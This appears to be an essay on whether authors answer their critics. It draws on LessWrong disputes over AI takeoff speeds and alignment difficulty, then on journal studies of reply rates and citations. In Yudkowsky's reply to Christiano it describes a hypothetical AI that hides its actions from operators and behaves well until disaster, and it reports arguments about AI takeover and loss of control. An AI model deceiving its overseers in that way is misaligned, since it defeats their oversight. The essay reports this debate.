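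Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. They are close relatives, yet only humans build rockets, so the AI that comes just before a world-changing one might be about as useful as a chimpanzee. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it all along. He also said he didn't feel he understood the fast-takeoff view, suspected that his list was missing its real arguments, and very much wanted to hear them.

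Yudkowsky commented briefly on Grace's article on Twitter that year, saying that many of its steps needed spelling out and that he hoped to write about them soon. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, copied the comments to LessWrong with a note that they weren't a proper response to either critic. He added remarks by Nate Soares, MIRI's director, who thought people often misread him as predicting that a single system would leap ahead while it was learning. Soares expected the main jumps to come from new systems, built in new ways, that improved much more steeply than the old ones. Grace replied on Facebook that she had meant jumps from one system to the next all along. None of these comments addressed Christiano's point about the slightly weaker AI.

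By April 2019, a user called SoerenMind had found no convincing rebuttal of Christiano's and AI Impacts' arguments against fast takeoff, and none that was longer than a comment or written by an established researcher. In *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019), SoerenMind asked whether this was because the debate was over, nobody had found the time, or the topic was too hard to explain. As time passed without such a rebuttal, SoerenMind thought it less likely that believers in fast takeoff were right.

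Another reader similarly accepted the basic arguments for a gradual takeoff but had held back from fully believing the conclusion because many people still disagreed with it. Even so, most of this reader's own research now assumed a gradual takeoff.

Holding back is reasonable if the people who disagree have good unpublished reasons, and Muehlhauser had described much the same situation at MIRI in 2013. But research has to start from some premise, and the reader had no definite one to use. They had no model of their own that predicted a fast takeoff, and nobody at MIRI had published one that answered Christiano.

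Bensinger replied to SoerenMind's question that MIRI hadn't had time to write a thorough response. He said readers shouldn't take this to mean that Yudkowsky, Soares and others now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant. He attributed the delay to "opportunity costs" and the many separate parts of MIRI's view. He also asked other researchers to keep working on the question rather than wait until Yudkowsky had time for a blog post.

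This was mostly an explanation without an answer, though Bensinger sketched two sources of the disagreement. Some people at MIRI suspected that the world already had more computing power than a powerful AI would need, so that a new algorithm could use it all at once. They also expected such an AI to depend on new insights. He compared the dispute to one between two people in the early 20th century guessing how powerful a nuclear bomb would be, one picturing improved TNT and the other a small sun.

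Readers could believe Bensinger's account of what his colleagues thought, which ruled out one explanation for the silence. SoerenMind's inference was already fairly weak because, by one account, MIRI had rarely answered criticisms of its strategy. But Bensinger's message gave readers no reason to think that MIRI's unwritten answer was good.

### Other people's answers

While MIRI was busy, several people tried to answer for it. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, thought the debate had been going on in scattered threads and linked to one of them. The reader who had held back went through its comments and found clarifications and disagreements over terms and intuitions, but hardly any rebuttals. Raemon reread the thread, agreed that it was less relevant than he had thought, and edited his answer. A reader can often check a claim that an answer exists elsewhere in a few minutes by reading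 the linked discussion.

Lukas Gloor wrote the longest of these replies, although he didn't consider himself a proponent of fast takeoff. One of his arguments was that a takeoff could look sudden even if progress was smooth. Developers don't release a new system every day, and if the curve is steep enough near the human level, a project with a two-month lead might be far enough ahead to take control. For example, if capability on some scale doubles smoothly every month, the leading project is always four times as capable as one two months behind.

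Gloor had never checked his intuitions with anyone who firmly believed in a fast takeoff, and he hoped readers who found his answer unconvincing wouldn't turn further against the idea. He was right to ask this of them, because a weak defense from one volunteer doesn't show that nobody else has a stronger one.

Søren Elverlin posted notes from a reading group that had discussed the essay. The group liked it but thought Christiano had merged the questions of how many months a takeoff lasts, how smooth progress is around the human level, and whether one project gets far ahead of the rest. Christiano had also asked for a historical example of an insight that suddenly solved a problem, and Elverlin offered matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing, where he said four insights had cut a calculation from a decade to a second. Christiano replied that the most famous of the faster methods,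 Strassen's algorithm, is slower than the textbook method for most matrices of reasonable size. Elverlin answered that another of his four insights, splitting the work among many computers, is in everyday use. Christiano replied to critics such as Elverlin during the years when he had no full answer from Yudkowsky.

### The answer when it came

Someone later asked Bensinger whether a longer reply had appeared, and he said it hadn't. The longer reply came on September 14, 2021, just over three and a half years after the essay. Richard Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, and Yudkowsky went through it in an online chat, quoting passages and commenting on each. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript, along with their conversation that followed.

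Yudkowsky attacked the second step of the argument, that a slightly weaker AI would have nearly the same effect. He argued that a forerunner can contain almost all of the technology and still achieve almost nothing. He couldn't think of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and ended up worth a tenth as much. AI could also cross thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught, but one that could hide everything might act. The two systems would be nearly identical in ability, but the operators would see only good behavior until the disaster.

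He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when most of the delay comes from regulators. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

His reply on chimpanzees addressed Christiano's central argument. He argued that evolution may not have been selecting for usefulness, but it changes only a few genes at a time and still got from an ape to a creature that can build a nuclear plant. He concluded that some small design changes must produce a much wider range of abilities, and that AI developers could come across one too. He thought Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence and then assumed, without further argument, that the difference would make progress smooth.

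This refutes any claim that a slightly weaker AI *must* have nearly the same effect, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that one usually does. Christiano thought his basic argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, while Yudkowsky struggled to think of one clear case in its favor. Neither took his examples from a list that someone else had compiled.

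Some readers were disappointed. One had expected more solid and better explained rebuttals, and thought Yudkowsky could make the case far better in a book, with help. Another calculated that the post should have moved their own model of the subject closer to Yudkowsky's view, but that their overall judgment should have moved away from it because they had expected a more convincing post. Readers who have waited years for an answer may well expect more from it than they would have in the first week.

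A small poll suggests that the answer persuaded people. Readers rated their position before and after reading, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Across 35 responses, the average rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7. Respondents had chosen to read a very long transcript and then fill in a form about it, so they may not have been typical. One commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky had made many arguments in the transcript and Christiano almost none.

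Part of the answer to the essay may already have been available. Yudkowsky kept referring to his long 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and one reader admitted that reading it more carefully would have taught them much of this earlier. But Christiano wrote his essay five years after the paper, so the paper couldn't discuss it, and this reader knew of nobody who had connected the two.

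The timestamps also indicate how long the answer took. Yudkowsky began just before 17:00 and had reached the discussion of chimpanzees by 18:38. Bensinger implied that a complete account of MIRI's view might have taken months, but this partial one took Yudkowsky an afternoon, plus whatever time others spent preparing the transcript. A user later added a link to the transcript under SoerenMind's old question.

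The dispute is still open. Scott Alexander later explained it to a wider audience in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*, presenting Christiano as the heir to Robin Hanson's side of the older debate with Yudkowsky. World output has not yet doubled in four years or in one, so Christiano's own test hasn't favored either side.

### A request for the strongest point

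Yudkowsky replied to his next prominent critic much sooner, and the reply angered some readers more than his silence had. In early 2023 he explained on the podcast *Bankless* why he expected AI to kill everyone. That March, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long post objecting to what Yudkowsky had said.

Yudkowsky commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked which part Pope considered strongest, so that he could test it as a sample of the rest if he had time. He also wondered why anyone would reply to a simplified, unrehearsed talk when he had published more detailed arguments.

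One user called this response "enraging", writing that people in the alignment field often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas, and this critic had. Another thought that Yudkowsky couldn't tell people to read his lengthy articles and then object to the length of theirs. This commenter also thought Yudkowsky had a special duty to engage because he was advocating policies that could raise the risk of war. The argument about duty is more interesting than the one about manners, because when an author wants governments to act on a claim, the people affected have a stronger interest in hearing objections answered than the readers of an ordinary blog post do.

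Others defended Yudkowsky. One wrote that he had already debated Christiano, Ngo and others at length, and that offering to answer one point was better than ignoring the post. Another said that not answering every careful criticism is different from being unwilling to engage with careful critics at all. A third argued that Pope was really addressing the podcast's audience, who could discuss the objections without Yudkowsky. On this view Yudkowsky had no duty to reply, and saying nothing would have been wiser than saying so little. A commenter had made a similar point to Dai in 2009, telling him that silence is the safe choice.

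One person suggested that Yudkowsky decide whether to read the post by using a prediction market, in which people would bet on whether he would find it worthwhile. Somebody set one up. At least one commenter responded to the whole post.

Pope answered that he was surest of his section on self-improvement, where he thought Yudkowsky was plainly wrong to say that current AI doesn't improve itself, but that he was more interested in a reply to his sections on evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had only meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope said it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would compare a person's lifetime of learning to a single run of a trained model. He thanked Yudkowsky for the clarification, added it to his post, and explained there why he still thought the argument was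 mistaken.

Two short comments from Yudkowsky corrected an error that everyone who read the post would otherwise have taken away. But the section on self-improvement wasn't representative of the whole post. It failed because Pope had misunderstood a spoken remark, which suggests that he may have misunderstood others. His argument about evolution depended much less on what Yudkowsky had meant in one sentence, and the reply on self-improvement didn't address it.

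One disappointed reader said that Yudkowsky's first comment had slightly lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would cause a disaster. This was premature, because Yudkowsky had asked for a sample before deciding whether the post was worth his time. If he would have made the same request about any long post, good or bad, the request was not evidence about whether Pope was right.

### Pope's turn to be criticized

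Within a few weeks, Pope expanded his argument about evolution into a separate post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 11, 2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Soares had pointed to human history as an example. Our ancestors changed slowly for millions of years, then took over the planet and started doing things that evolution had not selected for, such as using contraception.

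Pope argued that human progress became enormously faster because humans began passing substantial knowledge to their children, which let learning accumulate. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of this is usually lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. AI developers don't throw away nearly everything their systems learn, he argued, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

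He later put this in terms of probability. Soares's argument works if sudden human progress was very likely assuming learning systems generally tend to make such leaps, and very unlikely assuming they don't. Pope thought it was about equally likely either way, because the end of this waste would have produced it regardless. On his view, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and human history has no bearing on whether AI will make a similar leap.

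Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a different possibility in the comments, that a better algorithm might let one developer's training run produce important new abilities. Pope had written that he didn't expect any developer suddenly to get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes asked whether this was a bit of a straw man, since his own scenarios didn't require such an extreme jump. Pope replied that the post was mainly about evolution, which limited what its title claimed, and that sudden jumps from the sources Byrnes had mentioned were more likely.

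The post won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Two longer criticisms followed in October 2023. One was *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI. He thought Pope was dismissing too much, because two processes can differ in many ways and still share causes, so what happened in one may be a warning about the other.

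Pope's answer was longer than Mowshowitz's post. He said Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him and listed four passages as examples. In one, Pope had described what a developer would have to do to cause a sharp left turn *by the same mechanism as evolution*. Mowshowitz had objected that AI could become misaligned in many other ways, which Pope had never denied.

Mowshowitz worked through the answer in stages, late into the night. He accepted that he had taken one of Pope's statements more strongly than Pope intended, though he still couldn't see how else to read it, and he apologized for misreading another. He didn't change his mind on the main question, and he thought most of their remaining disagreement came from their different causal models. He promised to read any further replies but keep his own short, so that the discussion wouldn't become "an infinite time sink".

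This is about as thorough as answers on the forum get. The two still disagreed afterwards, but they knew which of their disagreements were real. A five-to-one rule can badly underestimate the work involved, since each of them wrote more than a post's worth of text about a single reply, and Pope stopped before adding a planned section on takeoff speeds.

Jan Kulveit, a third alignment researcher, objected to Pope's account of biology. Animals pass on what they learn in many ways, including teaching and imitation. Some monkeys have "mirror neurons", which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing, and these make up about 10% of neurons in two brain regions. Since animals already had such good ways around the loss that Pope described, Kulveit doubted that humans could still have made a large and easy gain by reducing it. He thought something else may well have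 started humans' rapid advance. It might have been a discovery as compact as symbolic language, and if so, human history could still be a warning about sudden leaps in AI.

Pope then wrote that he didn't want to spend even more time arguing over the post, and he pasted in the answers he had given Kulveit in earlier discussions. He argued that animals' other channels were already carrying about as much as they could, so they gave each generation only a fixed head start, and that only human culture could keep growing. Kulveit replied that the evidence clearly contradicted this. He also complained that Pope's position kept shifting toward more general statements, which were harder to refute and less relevant to AI.

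Pope explained why he was stopping and also answered the objection, since the text he pasted addressed its merits. Old answers can't cover anything new in a criticism, but they take almost no effort to repeat, and readers of Kulveit's post could see both sides in one place. More authors could do this when someone repeats a familiar objection.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum cited the post as support for calling the comparison with evolution "now-debunked". RobertM, a LessWrong administrator, objected that the post had drawn substantial criticism, which seemed to him more right than wrong, and that Pope appeared to have misunderstood the view he was attacking. Pope answered his critics at great length, but the essay did not mention them, so its readers would have learned of the dispute only by following the link and reading past the end of the post.

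### Each side skims the other

Late in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a post that AI would be easy to control. One critic posted quick reactions, summed up as "unimpressed", and said they seemed worth sharing since there was nothing more polished. Pope replied that he had only briefly skimmed the response and would answer "even more briefly".

Pope accused the critic of reading just far enough to recognize arguments the critic had dismissed before. For example, Pope and Belrose had called AI systems "white boxes", and the critic took this as a claim that researchers understand what goes on inside them. Pope said he and Belrose had meant that developers can adjust a system's internals directly during training, whether or not anyone understands them. He wished the critic had either read the post properly or not responded.

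Pope's complaint was reasonable, but he too had skimmed before making it. A commenter noticed that each side was accusing the other of misunderstanding and getting more annoyed, and suggested that they talk in real time. The commenter also doubted that a half-baked reaction is always better than none. The quick reactions covered the whole post, and Pope disputed the readings behind them before anyone could get to the arguments. Yudkowsky's brief reply to Pope had worked better because he asked a question and then dealt with a specific point.

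### Answered but unresolved

Matthew Barnett's dispute with MIRI drew many replies. In October 2023 he published a post arguing that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they once had. GPT-4 seemed to understand human values fairly well, and he read MIRI's older writing as predicting that giving a machine that understanding would be a hard part of alignment. He had first made the argument in a comment, which he later marked as superseded by the post.

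People on MIRI's side usually answer arguments like this by saying that they never doubted a powerful AI could work out what humans want, and that they worry about whether it would care. Pope's critic made the same distinction when responding to Pope and Belrose's joint post. Barnett, though, had argued that developers now had a program that could judge outcomes roughly as a person would, and that they could use such a program to say what they wanted from an AI. He had not claimed that GPT-4 cares about anything.

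Bensinger took part in the discussion under the post, so Barnett's objection was not ignored. But the two sides disagreed about what MIRI had originally predicted, and each new reply added another interpretation of the old texts.

The post came up again in LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess older posts and vote on them. One user was torn about nominating it. They thought perhaps the most important question was the one it raised, why some alignment researchers think the problem is very hard and others think it fairly easy. But they thought the discussion had made essentially no progress, which they blamed on Barnett's confrontational tone. They preferred Zack Davis's series of invented dialogues on the same questions between two characters called Doomimir and Simplicia. The user feared that if researchers stay divided without knowing why, their public statements will nearly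 cancel each other out.

The structure of the argument seems a more likely cause than tone, though tone may have played a part. Barnett was asking people to admit that they had been wrong, which required agreement about what they had said. Davis's characters had no past statements to defend, so they could discuss whether alignment is hard.

### A reviewer who got a reply

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A blogger who sympathized with them responded to a batch of the book's many reviews together. When one reviewer complained about how he had been treated, the blogger replied at length.

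The blogger told the reviewer that he would have ignored the same complaint from nearly all the others, but he thought this reviewer was saying "actual things that matter" and not standard nonsense. He then explained that he had read the review not as a set of claims about the state of alignment research, as the reviewer had summarized it, but as hostility, accusations of bad reasoning, and an unsupported assertion that the problem of giving an AI human values had been solved.

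The blogger's policy is to answer people he takes seriously, so the reviewers he didn't answer could infer that he thought little of their complaints, but not that he had no answer to them. In any case, he wasn't replying as an author of the book, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

### Objections that few people saw

These disputes were all well known on the forums, and well-known disputes are the most likely to get an answer eventually. Most objections have nobody asking for a reply, but Christiano was a prominent author, and his essay drew a public question about the missing rebuttal, a follow-up to that question and finally a request from Ngo.

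During the argument about the podcast, Yudkowsky advised Pope to engage with one item from "A List of Lethalities", a long catalog of reasons to expect disaster. Pope replied that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post about item 16, on whether training an AI toward a goal makes it pursue that goal. Since then, the post had drawn less than 5% as many comments as his objections to the podcast drew in a day. One reader had suggested that Pope simply came across the podcast first, but withdrew the idea and found his irritation much more reasonable. Another commenter thought off-the-cuff talks attract discussion because finding flaws in them is fun.

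The earlier post was closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for, but he answered Pope's later post, which responded to a popular podcast. Critics who want an answer can draw the uncomfortable lesson that responding to a popular podcast may work better than writing about the text its author considers his best.

Christiano's essay also drew a lesser-known reply, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, while the essay was still recent. The post examined his treatment of evolution, which Yudkowsky would discuss at length in 2021. SoerenMind had asked for rebuttals longer than a comment, but none of the eight answers mentions this post by name.

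Neither post can safely be called unanswered. Yudkowsky discussed evolution with many people after 2022, and Christiano returned to takeoff speeds repeatedly, so an answer to the substance could be in a thread that doesn't link back to the post. Few readers will search years of comments to check on a post they have barely heard of, so an obscure objection can go unanswered for years without anyone confirming it.

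This makes the cases people remember misleading. Suppose authors eventually answer 80% of famous objections and 30% of the rest, and 20 objections in every 1,000 are famous. They would answer 16 of the famous ones and 294 of the others, or 31% overall. Someone who knew only the famous disputes would think the forum's authors were more than twice as responsive as they are. They would also read too much into an unanswered objection to an obscure post, because they would expect a reply that authors usually don't give.

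A reader who cares about such an objection can ask the author to respond to it, as Ngo asked Yudkowsky and Dai asked MIRI.

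## How often authors answer critics in scientific journals

Researchers have counted authors' replies in scientific journals, but nobody seems to have done so for LessWrong. The most useful count comes from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal whose website publishes readers' "rapid responses" to its papers. These are public, like forum comments, and authors can leave them unanswered.

### The count at the *BMJ*

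In 2010 Gøtzsche and colleagues reported on 350 research papers and the rapid responses to them from October 2005 to September 2007. They looked for substantive criticism, meaning a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable.

They found substantive criticism of 105 papers (30%). The authors had responded in 47 of those cases (45%). Allowing for chance, the underlying response rate could plausibly be from 35% to 54%.

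Two editors graded each criticism as minor, moderate or major, and judged whether each reply dealt with it fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then asked the critics to judge the replies they had received, and 85% of the critics did.

The criticisms that authors answered and the ones they ignored had the same average severity score, 2.2. Severe criticisms did not get worse replies than mild ones, whether the editors or the critics judged the replies.

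The editors and critics disagreed strongly about how good the replies were. On a scale where 1 was a full answer, 2 a partial answer and 3 no answer, the editors' average score was 1.4 and the critics' was 2.3. Critics may be too attached to their objections to notice when someone has answered them, but they may also understand those objections better than an editor does. Either way, a count of unanswered objections depends heavily on who is judging, and Karl's count for Ruth's post would probably be higher than a bystander's.

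Schriger and Altman (2010) noted in an editorial in the same journal, *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, that the few earlier studies had also found post-publication review inadequate. Davis (2010), in *Post-publication Review*, called it an inadequate substitute for peer review before publication, though a distinct addition to it. Most forum posts have only post-publication review.

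### Severity and correctness

Readers of the *BMJ* could therefore tell little about how serious a criticism was from an author's failure to reply. If severe criticisms had deterred authors from replying, the unanswered ones would have been more severe on average, but they weren't. Authors were about as likely to ignore a severe criticism as a mild one (a likelihood ratio of about 1), although a study of 105 papers could easily miss a small difference.

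Silence may still have been evidence about whether a criticism was correct, because the editors graded only how much damage a criticism could do. A reader's claim that the researchers had mixed up their treatment and control groups, for example, would be severe even if the reader had misread a table and was wrong. The study didn't establish which of the 105 criticisms were right, which is what someone relying on a paper most wants to know.

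The study's results don't show whether silence was more likely after a correct criticism than after a mistaken one. Suppose 50 of the criticisms were correct and 55 were mistaken. If the authors answered 12 of the correct ones and 35 of the mistaken ones, silence was about twice as likely after a correct criticism (38 of 50) as after a mistaken one (20 of 55). If they instead answered 22 of the correct ones and 25 of the mistaken ones, silence was almost equally likely after either. In both cases they would have answered 47 in all, as they did, and the answered and unanswered criticisms could have been equally severe.

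So the *BMJ* figures count against the common suspicion that authors answer minor criticisms and avoid serious ones. They don't rule out the more worrying possibility that authors reply only when they can see what is wrong with a criticism.

### When an editor chooses the criticism

Most journals don't have an open comment section like the *BMJ*'s. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) checked the policies of 330 leading journals in 22 fields and found that 123 of them (37%) offered no way to publish a criticism of an earlier paper. In mathematics, only 2 of the 15 journals offered a way to do so.

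The others often set tight limits on length and timing. Among journals that stated these limits, the medians were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* accepted letters of up to 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words and two weeks.

The researchers then drew a random sample of 2,066 papers from 2018, about ten from each journal that accepted criticism. Only 39 papers (1.9%) had published criticisms linked from their web pages. These papers had 58 criticisms in total, and their authors replied to 44 of them (76%).

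In 41 of those 44 replies, the authors maintained that their core claims were unchanged. Only two replies included new data, and only four included new analyses. Two of the 58 criticisms led to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues remark that authors seemed "almost entirely immune" to criticism, though they didn't assess whether the replies were justified. Half of the criticisms were 251 words or shorter, and 51 of the 58 included no data or analysis of their own. Such letters can raise good questions, but they will seldom force an author to withdraw a conclusion.

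Economists have studied longer and more demanding criticisms. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, collected all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. In that journal, a comment is a paper that challenges an earlier one, often by testing whether the earlier results hold up under a different analysis. The original authors published replies to 37 of the 56, or 66%.

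| Where the criticism appeared | Criticisms | Answered | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* rapid responses, 2005–2007 | 105 criticized papers | 47 | 45% |
| Leading journals, papers from 2018 (Hardwicke and colleagues) | 58 | 44 | 76% |
| *American Economic Review*, 2010–2020 (Ankel-Peters and colleagues) | 56 | 37 | 66% |

Authors answered least often at the *BMJ*, where critics could post online without the selection that printed letters go through. In the sample from 2018, authors also replied more often to letters and commentaries than to comments on a web page. One likely reason is that when an editor publishes a criticism, the author knows that somebody else takes it seriously. The author is also less likely to miss it. The *American Economic Review* sends each comment to the original author to referee, so authors there can't plausibly claim not to have seen it.

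Even so, a missing reply in that journal is hard to interpret. Authors have no automatic right to reply. They must discuss the issues in substance, and the journal sends their reply to the critic and other referees, so some may have written replies that the editors rejected. Others may have agreed with the comment. A survey of both sides by Ankel-Peters and colleagues is consistent with this. People from debates without a reply overwhelmingly described the interaction as positive or neutral, while a considerable share of those from debates with a reply were unhappy with it. However, only 25 people answered this question about debates without a reply.

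Habryka worried that an expectation of replies drives away authors, and it may also drive away critics. Robert Moffitt, a former editor of the journal, suspected that many economists avoid writing comments because the author will almost surely answer a negative one, starting months of debate. He thought they would rather write a new paper that criticizes the old one in passing. Comments made up more than a tenth of the journal's papers in the 1980s and into the 1990s, but only 2% or 3% in recent years.

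### Rules without anyone to enforce them

Medical journals have formally adopted something like the duty Achmiz wanted. According to *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says authors are obliged to respond to substantive criticisms of their articles.

Such rules may not achieve much. Many journals belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines require journals to allow debate after publication. Yet 83 of the 123 journals that Hardwicke and colleagues found to offer no route for criticism were members. Of the 58 published criticisms, 35 came from clinical medicine, where editors are most likely to know about the obligation to reply. Hardwicke and colleagues do not report a reply rate for medicine alone, but across the whole sample, authors left 14 criticisms unanswered.

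Journals can also prevent an answer. *COMPare* describes a team's letters to five medical journals about 58 clinical trials that had misreported their outcomes, the results the trials' researchers had said in advance they would measure. Researchers might plan to report deaths and then report blood pressure instead. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the initial letters they received, so the researchers behind the trials in those two journals never had a public criticism to respond to, and their silence is not evidence about whether the criticism was right.

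Elsewhere, the researchers responded at length, but the team found that their responses often contained inaccurate statements and misunderstandings, and commonly used personal attacks, distraction and denial. The team then sent letters correcting the errors. *The Lancet* published two of these, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* printed none, though both accepted comments online. A reader of the printed journals would mostly have found a criticism and an answer, and assumed the matter was closed. The team was judging replies to its own letters, and the *BMJ* study gives good reason to expect critics to judge replies harshly. But it is easier to check whether a paper reports the outcomes its authors promised than to check most objections.

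### PubPeer

The closest scientific equivalent to a forum thread is PubPeer, a website where people can discuss any published paper. According to PubPeer's help page, authors receive alerts about comments, critics can remain anonymous, and the site doesn't review comments scientifically. Authors can't usually rely on an editor to keep out a bad criticism, but because of the alerts they have less excuse than Ruth for not knowing about it.

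In *Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science*, Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi analyzed 8,121 cases between 2013 and 2025 in which an author responded to a comment on a paper. They looked at each author's first response in a thread. Some authors acknowledged the comment without continuing the discussion. Others denied that it was relevant, challenged it or responded constructively.

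The collection contains only threads in which an author responded, so its 8,121 responses can't show how often authors there stay silent. If there were 20,000 threads in total, the response rate would be about 41%, and if there were 100,000, about 8%. Even the true rate would overstate how often authors answer on the merits, since some of these responses only acknowledged the comment.

### How far the figures apply to a forum

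The *BMJ*'s 45% is the best guide to how often authors reply on a forum, because readers there criticized papers in public and authors could choose whether to reply. It is probably still too high for LessWrong, because the *BMJ*'s authors had published in a prestigious journal and had professional reputations to protect, while Ruth may have written her post over a weekend under a pseudonym.

The higher rates in the other two studies are less relevant because editors had chosen the criticisms. The editors had presumably rejected many weak or repetitive letters, while forum authors have to sort through such criticisms themselves.

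Word limits also affect how much work a reply takes. An author can usually answer a 175-word letter in an hour or two, but a forum critic may write 750 words, as Achmiz once did, and add another 750 the next day. Forum authors do have room to answer properly, though, which journal authors might not. The replies that Hardwicke and colleagues studied rarely included new data, so most of those authors did nothing comparable to rerunning Ruth's experiment.

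Deadlines for letters make journal authors look more responsive, partly by excluding late objections, however good they are. If *The Lancet* accepts letters for only two weeks, nearly every author who gets one still works on the subject and remembers the paper. By contrast, Karl may object to Ruth's forum post three years later, when she has left the forum. Hardwicke and colleagues think such limits have no scientific justification, since somebody may notice an important flaw at any time.

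Journal critics generally sign their names. Only one of the 58 criticisms from 2018 papers was anonymous. An author may feel more pressure to answer a colleague who might later review a grant application than to answer a stranger with a username. A named critic also has something to lose by making a careless accusation. On LessWrong, a pseudonym can serve some of the same purpose, but only if it has a long record.

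### What criticism does to a paper's later use

Even if an author never replies, later researchers could take the criticism into account. In the cases people have measured, most apparently don't.

In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington published a study of seven fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. The seven papers had 2,982 citations in total and their 24 rebuttals had 323, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). On average, the original papers received 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

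All seven articles had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011), other scientists cited them just as often after the rebuttals as before, and only 5% of the citations were critical. Papers that cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original article, while papers that cited no rebuttal accepted it uncritically. The researchers had to add a category for papers that cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the article it rebutted.

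The sample was small, with seven papers from one field, and the researchers weren't outsiders, since Hilborn had himself written rebuttals of a prominent fisheries paper. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen also pointed out that scientists in his field stop citing a discredited paper. They have no reason to cite the rebuttal either, so a study of citations would miss them. This may explain why the rebuttals were cited so rarely, but it can't explain why the original papers were still cited at the same rate.

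Papers that cite a disputed study don't always cite it for the disputed claim. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 study of marine life. The study's press release highlighted a projection that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, which provoked much of the controversy. Only 11% of the citing papers mentioned that projection. Most of the others could have cited the study for something nobody disputed.

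The projection's author later answered his critics by writing a paper with many of them. Together they reversed the projection and expected rebuilding in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. A 2010 news report still carried the line "Fish stocks eaten to extinction by 2050" and mentioned neither the joint paper nor any of the 11 rebuttals.

A much larger study, *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024), supports the finding about citations. Chen and colleagues gathered more than 3,000 critical letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and a group of physics journals. Critics tend to choose papers that are already popular, and *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) reported that papers criticized in comments have high impact. To account for this, they matched each criticized paper with an uncriticized one from the same journal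 and field, of about the same age and with about as many citations so far. They then compared how fast the citations grew over the next three years.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference, except in one group of physics journals, where criticized papers did slightly better. Researchers whose papers were criticized also kept publishing as much as comparable researchers, with as much impact. Early criticism may reduce citations. In *Nature*, *Science* and *Physical Review Letters*, papers that drew a letter in their year of publication tended to gain fewer citations than expected, but Chen and colleagues could not rule out that this was noise.

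They think the main reason is that few people see the letters. In the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticized study in the first years also cited the letter, and the share fell over time. Those that did were mostly on closely related topics. Some of the letters, including about a third of a sample from *PNAS*, weren't really criticisms, which would make any effect harder to detect. But the economists read every comment in their own study, and their results were similar.

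Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that the criticized papers in the *American Economic Review* averaged 74 citations per year after the comment appeared, compared with seven for the comment. Of these papers, 82% were cited more per year after the comment than before. The pattern held even when the researchers thought that anyone citing the paper should also mention the comment. They also describe a study by Coupé and Reed, who compared 204 replications in economics with matched papers that nobody had replicated and found no loss of citations either.

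Lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation. After the comments appeared, 68 of the original authors cited their own criticized papers in 190 later papers, only 22 of which (12%) mentioned the comment. These authors had presumably seen it, since the journal asks them to referee comments on their work. Some may have thought the comment was wrong. In the survey, original authors and critics disagreed sharply about whether other researchers should cite the comments. The economists' own ratings were closer to the critics', whereas the *BMJ*'s editors had judged authors' replies far more favorably than the critics did.

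Medical research has more important later uses than citation, such as informing guidelines for doctors. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2002, Richard Horton, then editor of *The Lancet*, examined letters in his journal about three trials of treatments for high blood pressure. According to *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns*, he wanted to know how far the letters' recommendations had reached later guidelines. He argued that guideline writers should take such letters into account. The letters could then affect patients whose doctors follow the guidelines.

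These studies suggest that a reply reaches fewer people than the criticism does. In the *American Economic Review*, original papers averaged 567 total citations, comments 56 and replies 30. Even if Ruth wrote an excellent answer to Karl in a journal, most people who cited her detector would probably see neither his objection nor her answer. The studies don't compare the later citations of papers whose authors replied with those of papers whose authors stayed silent.

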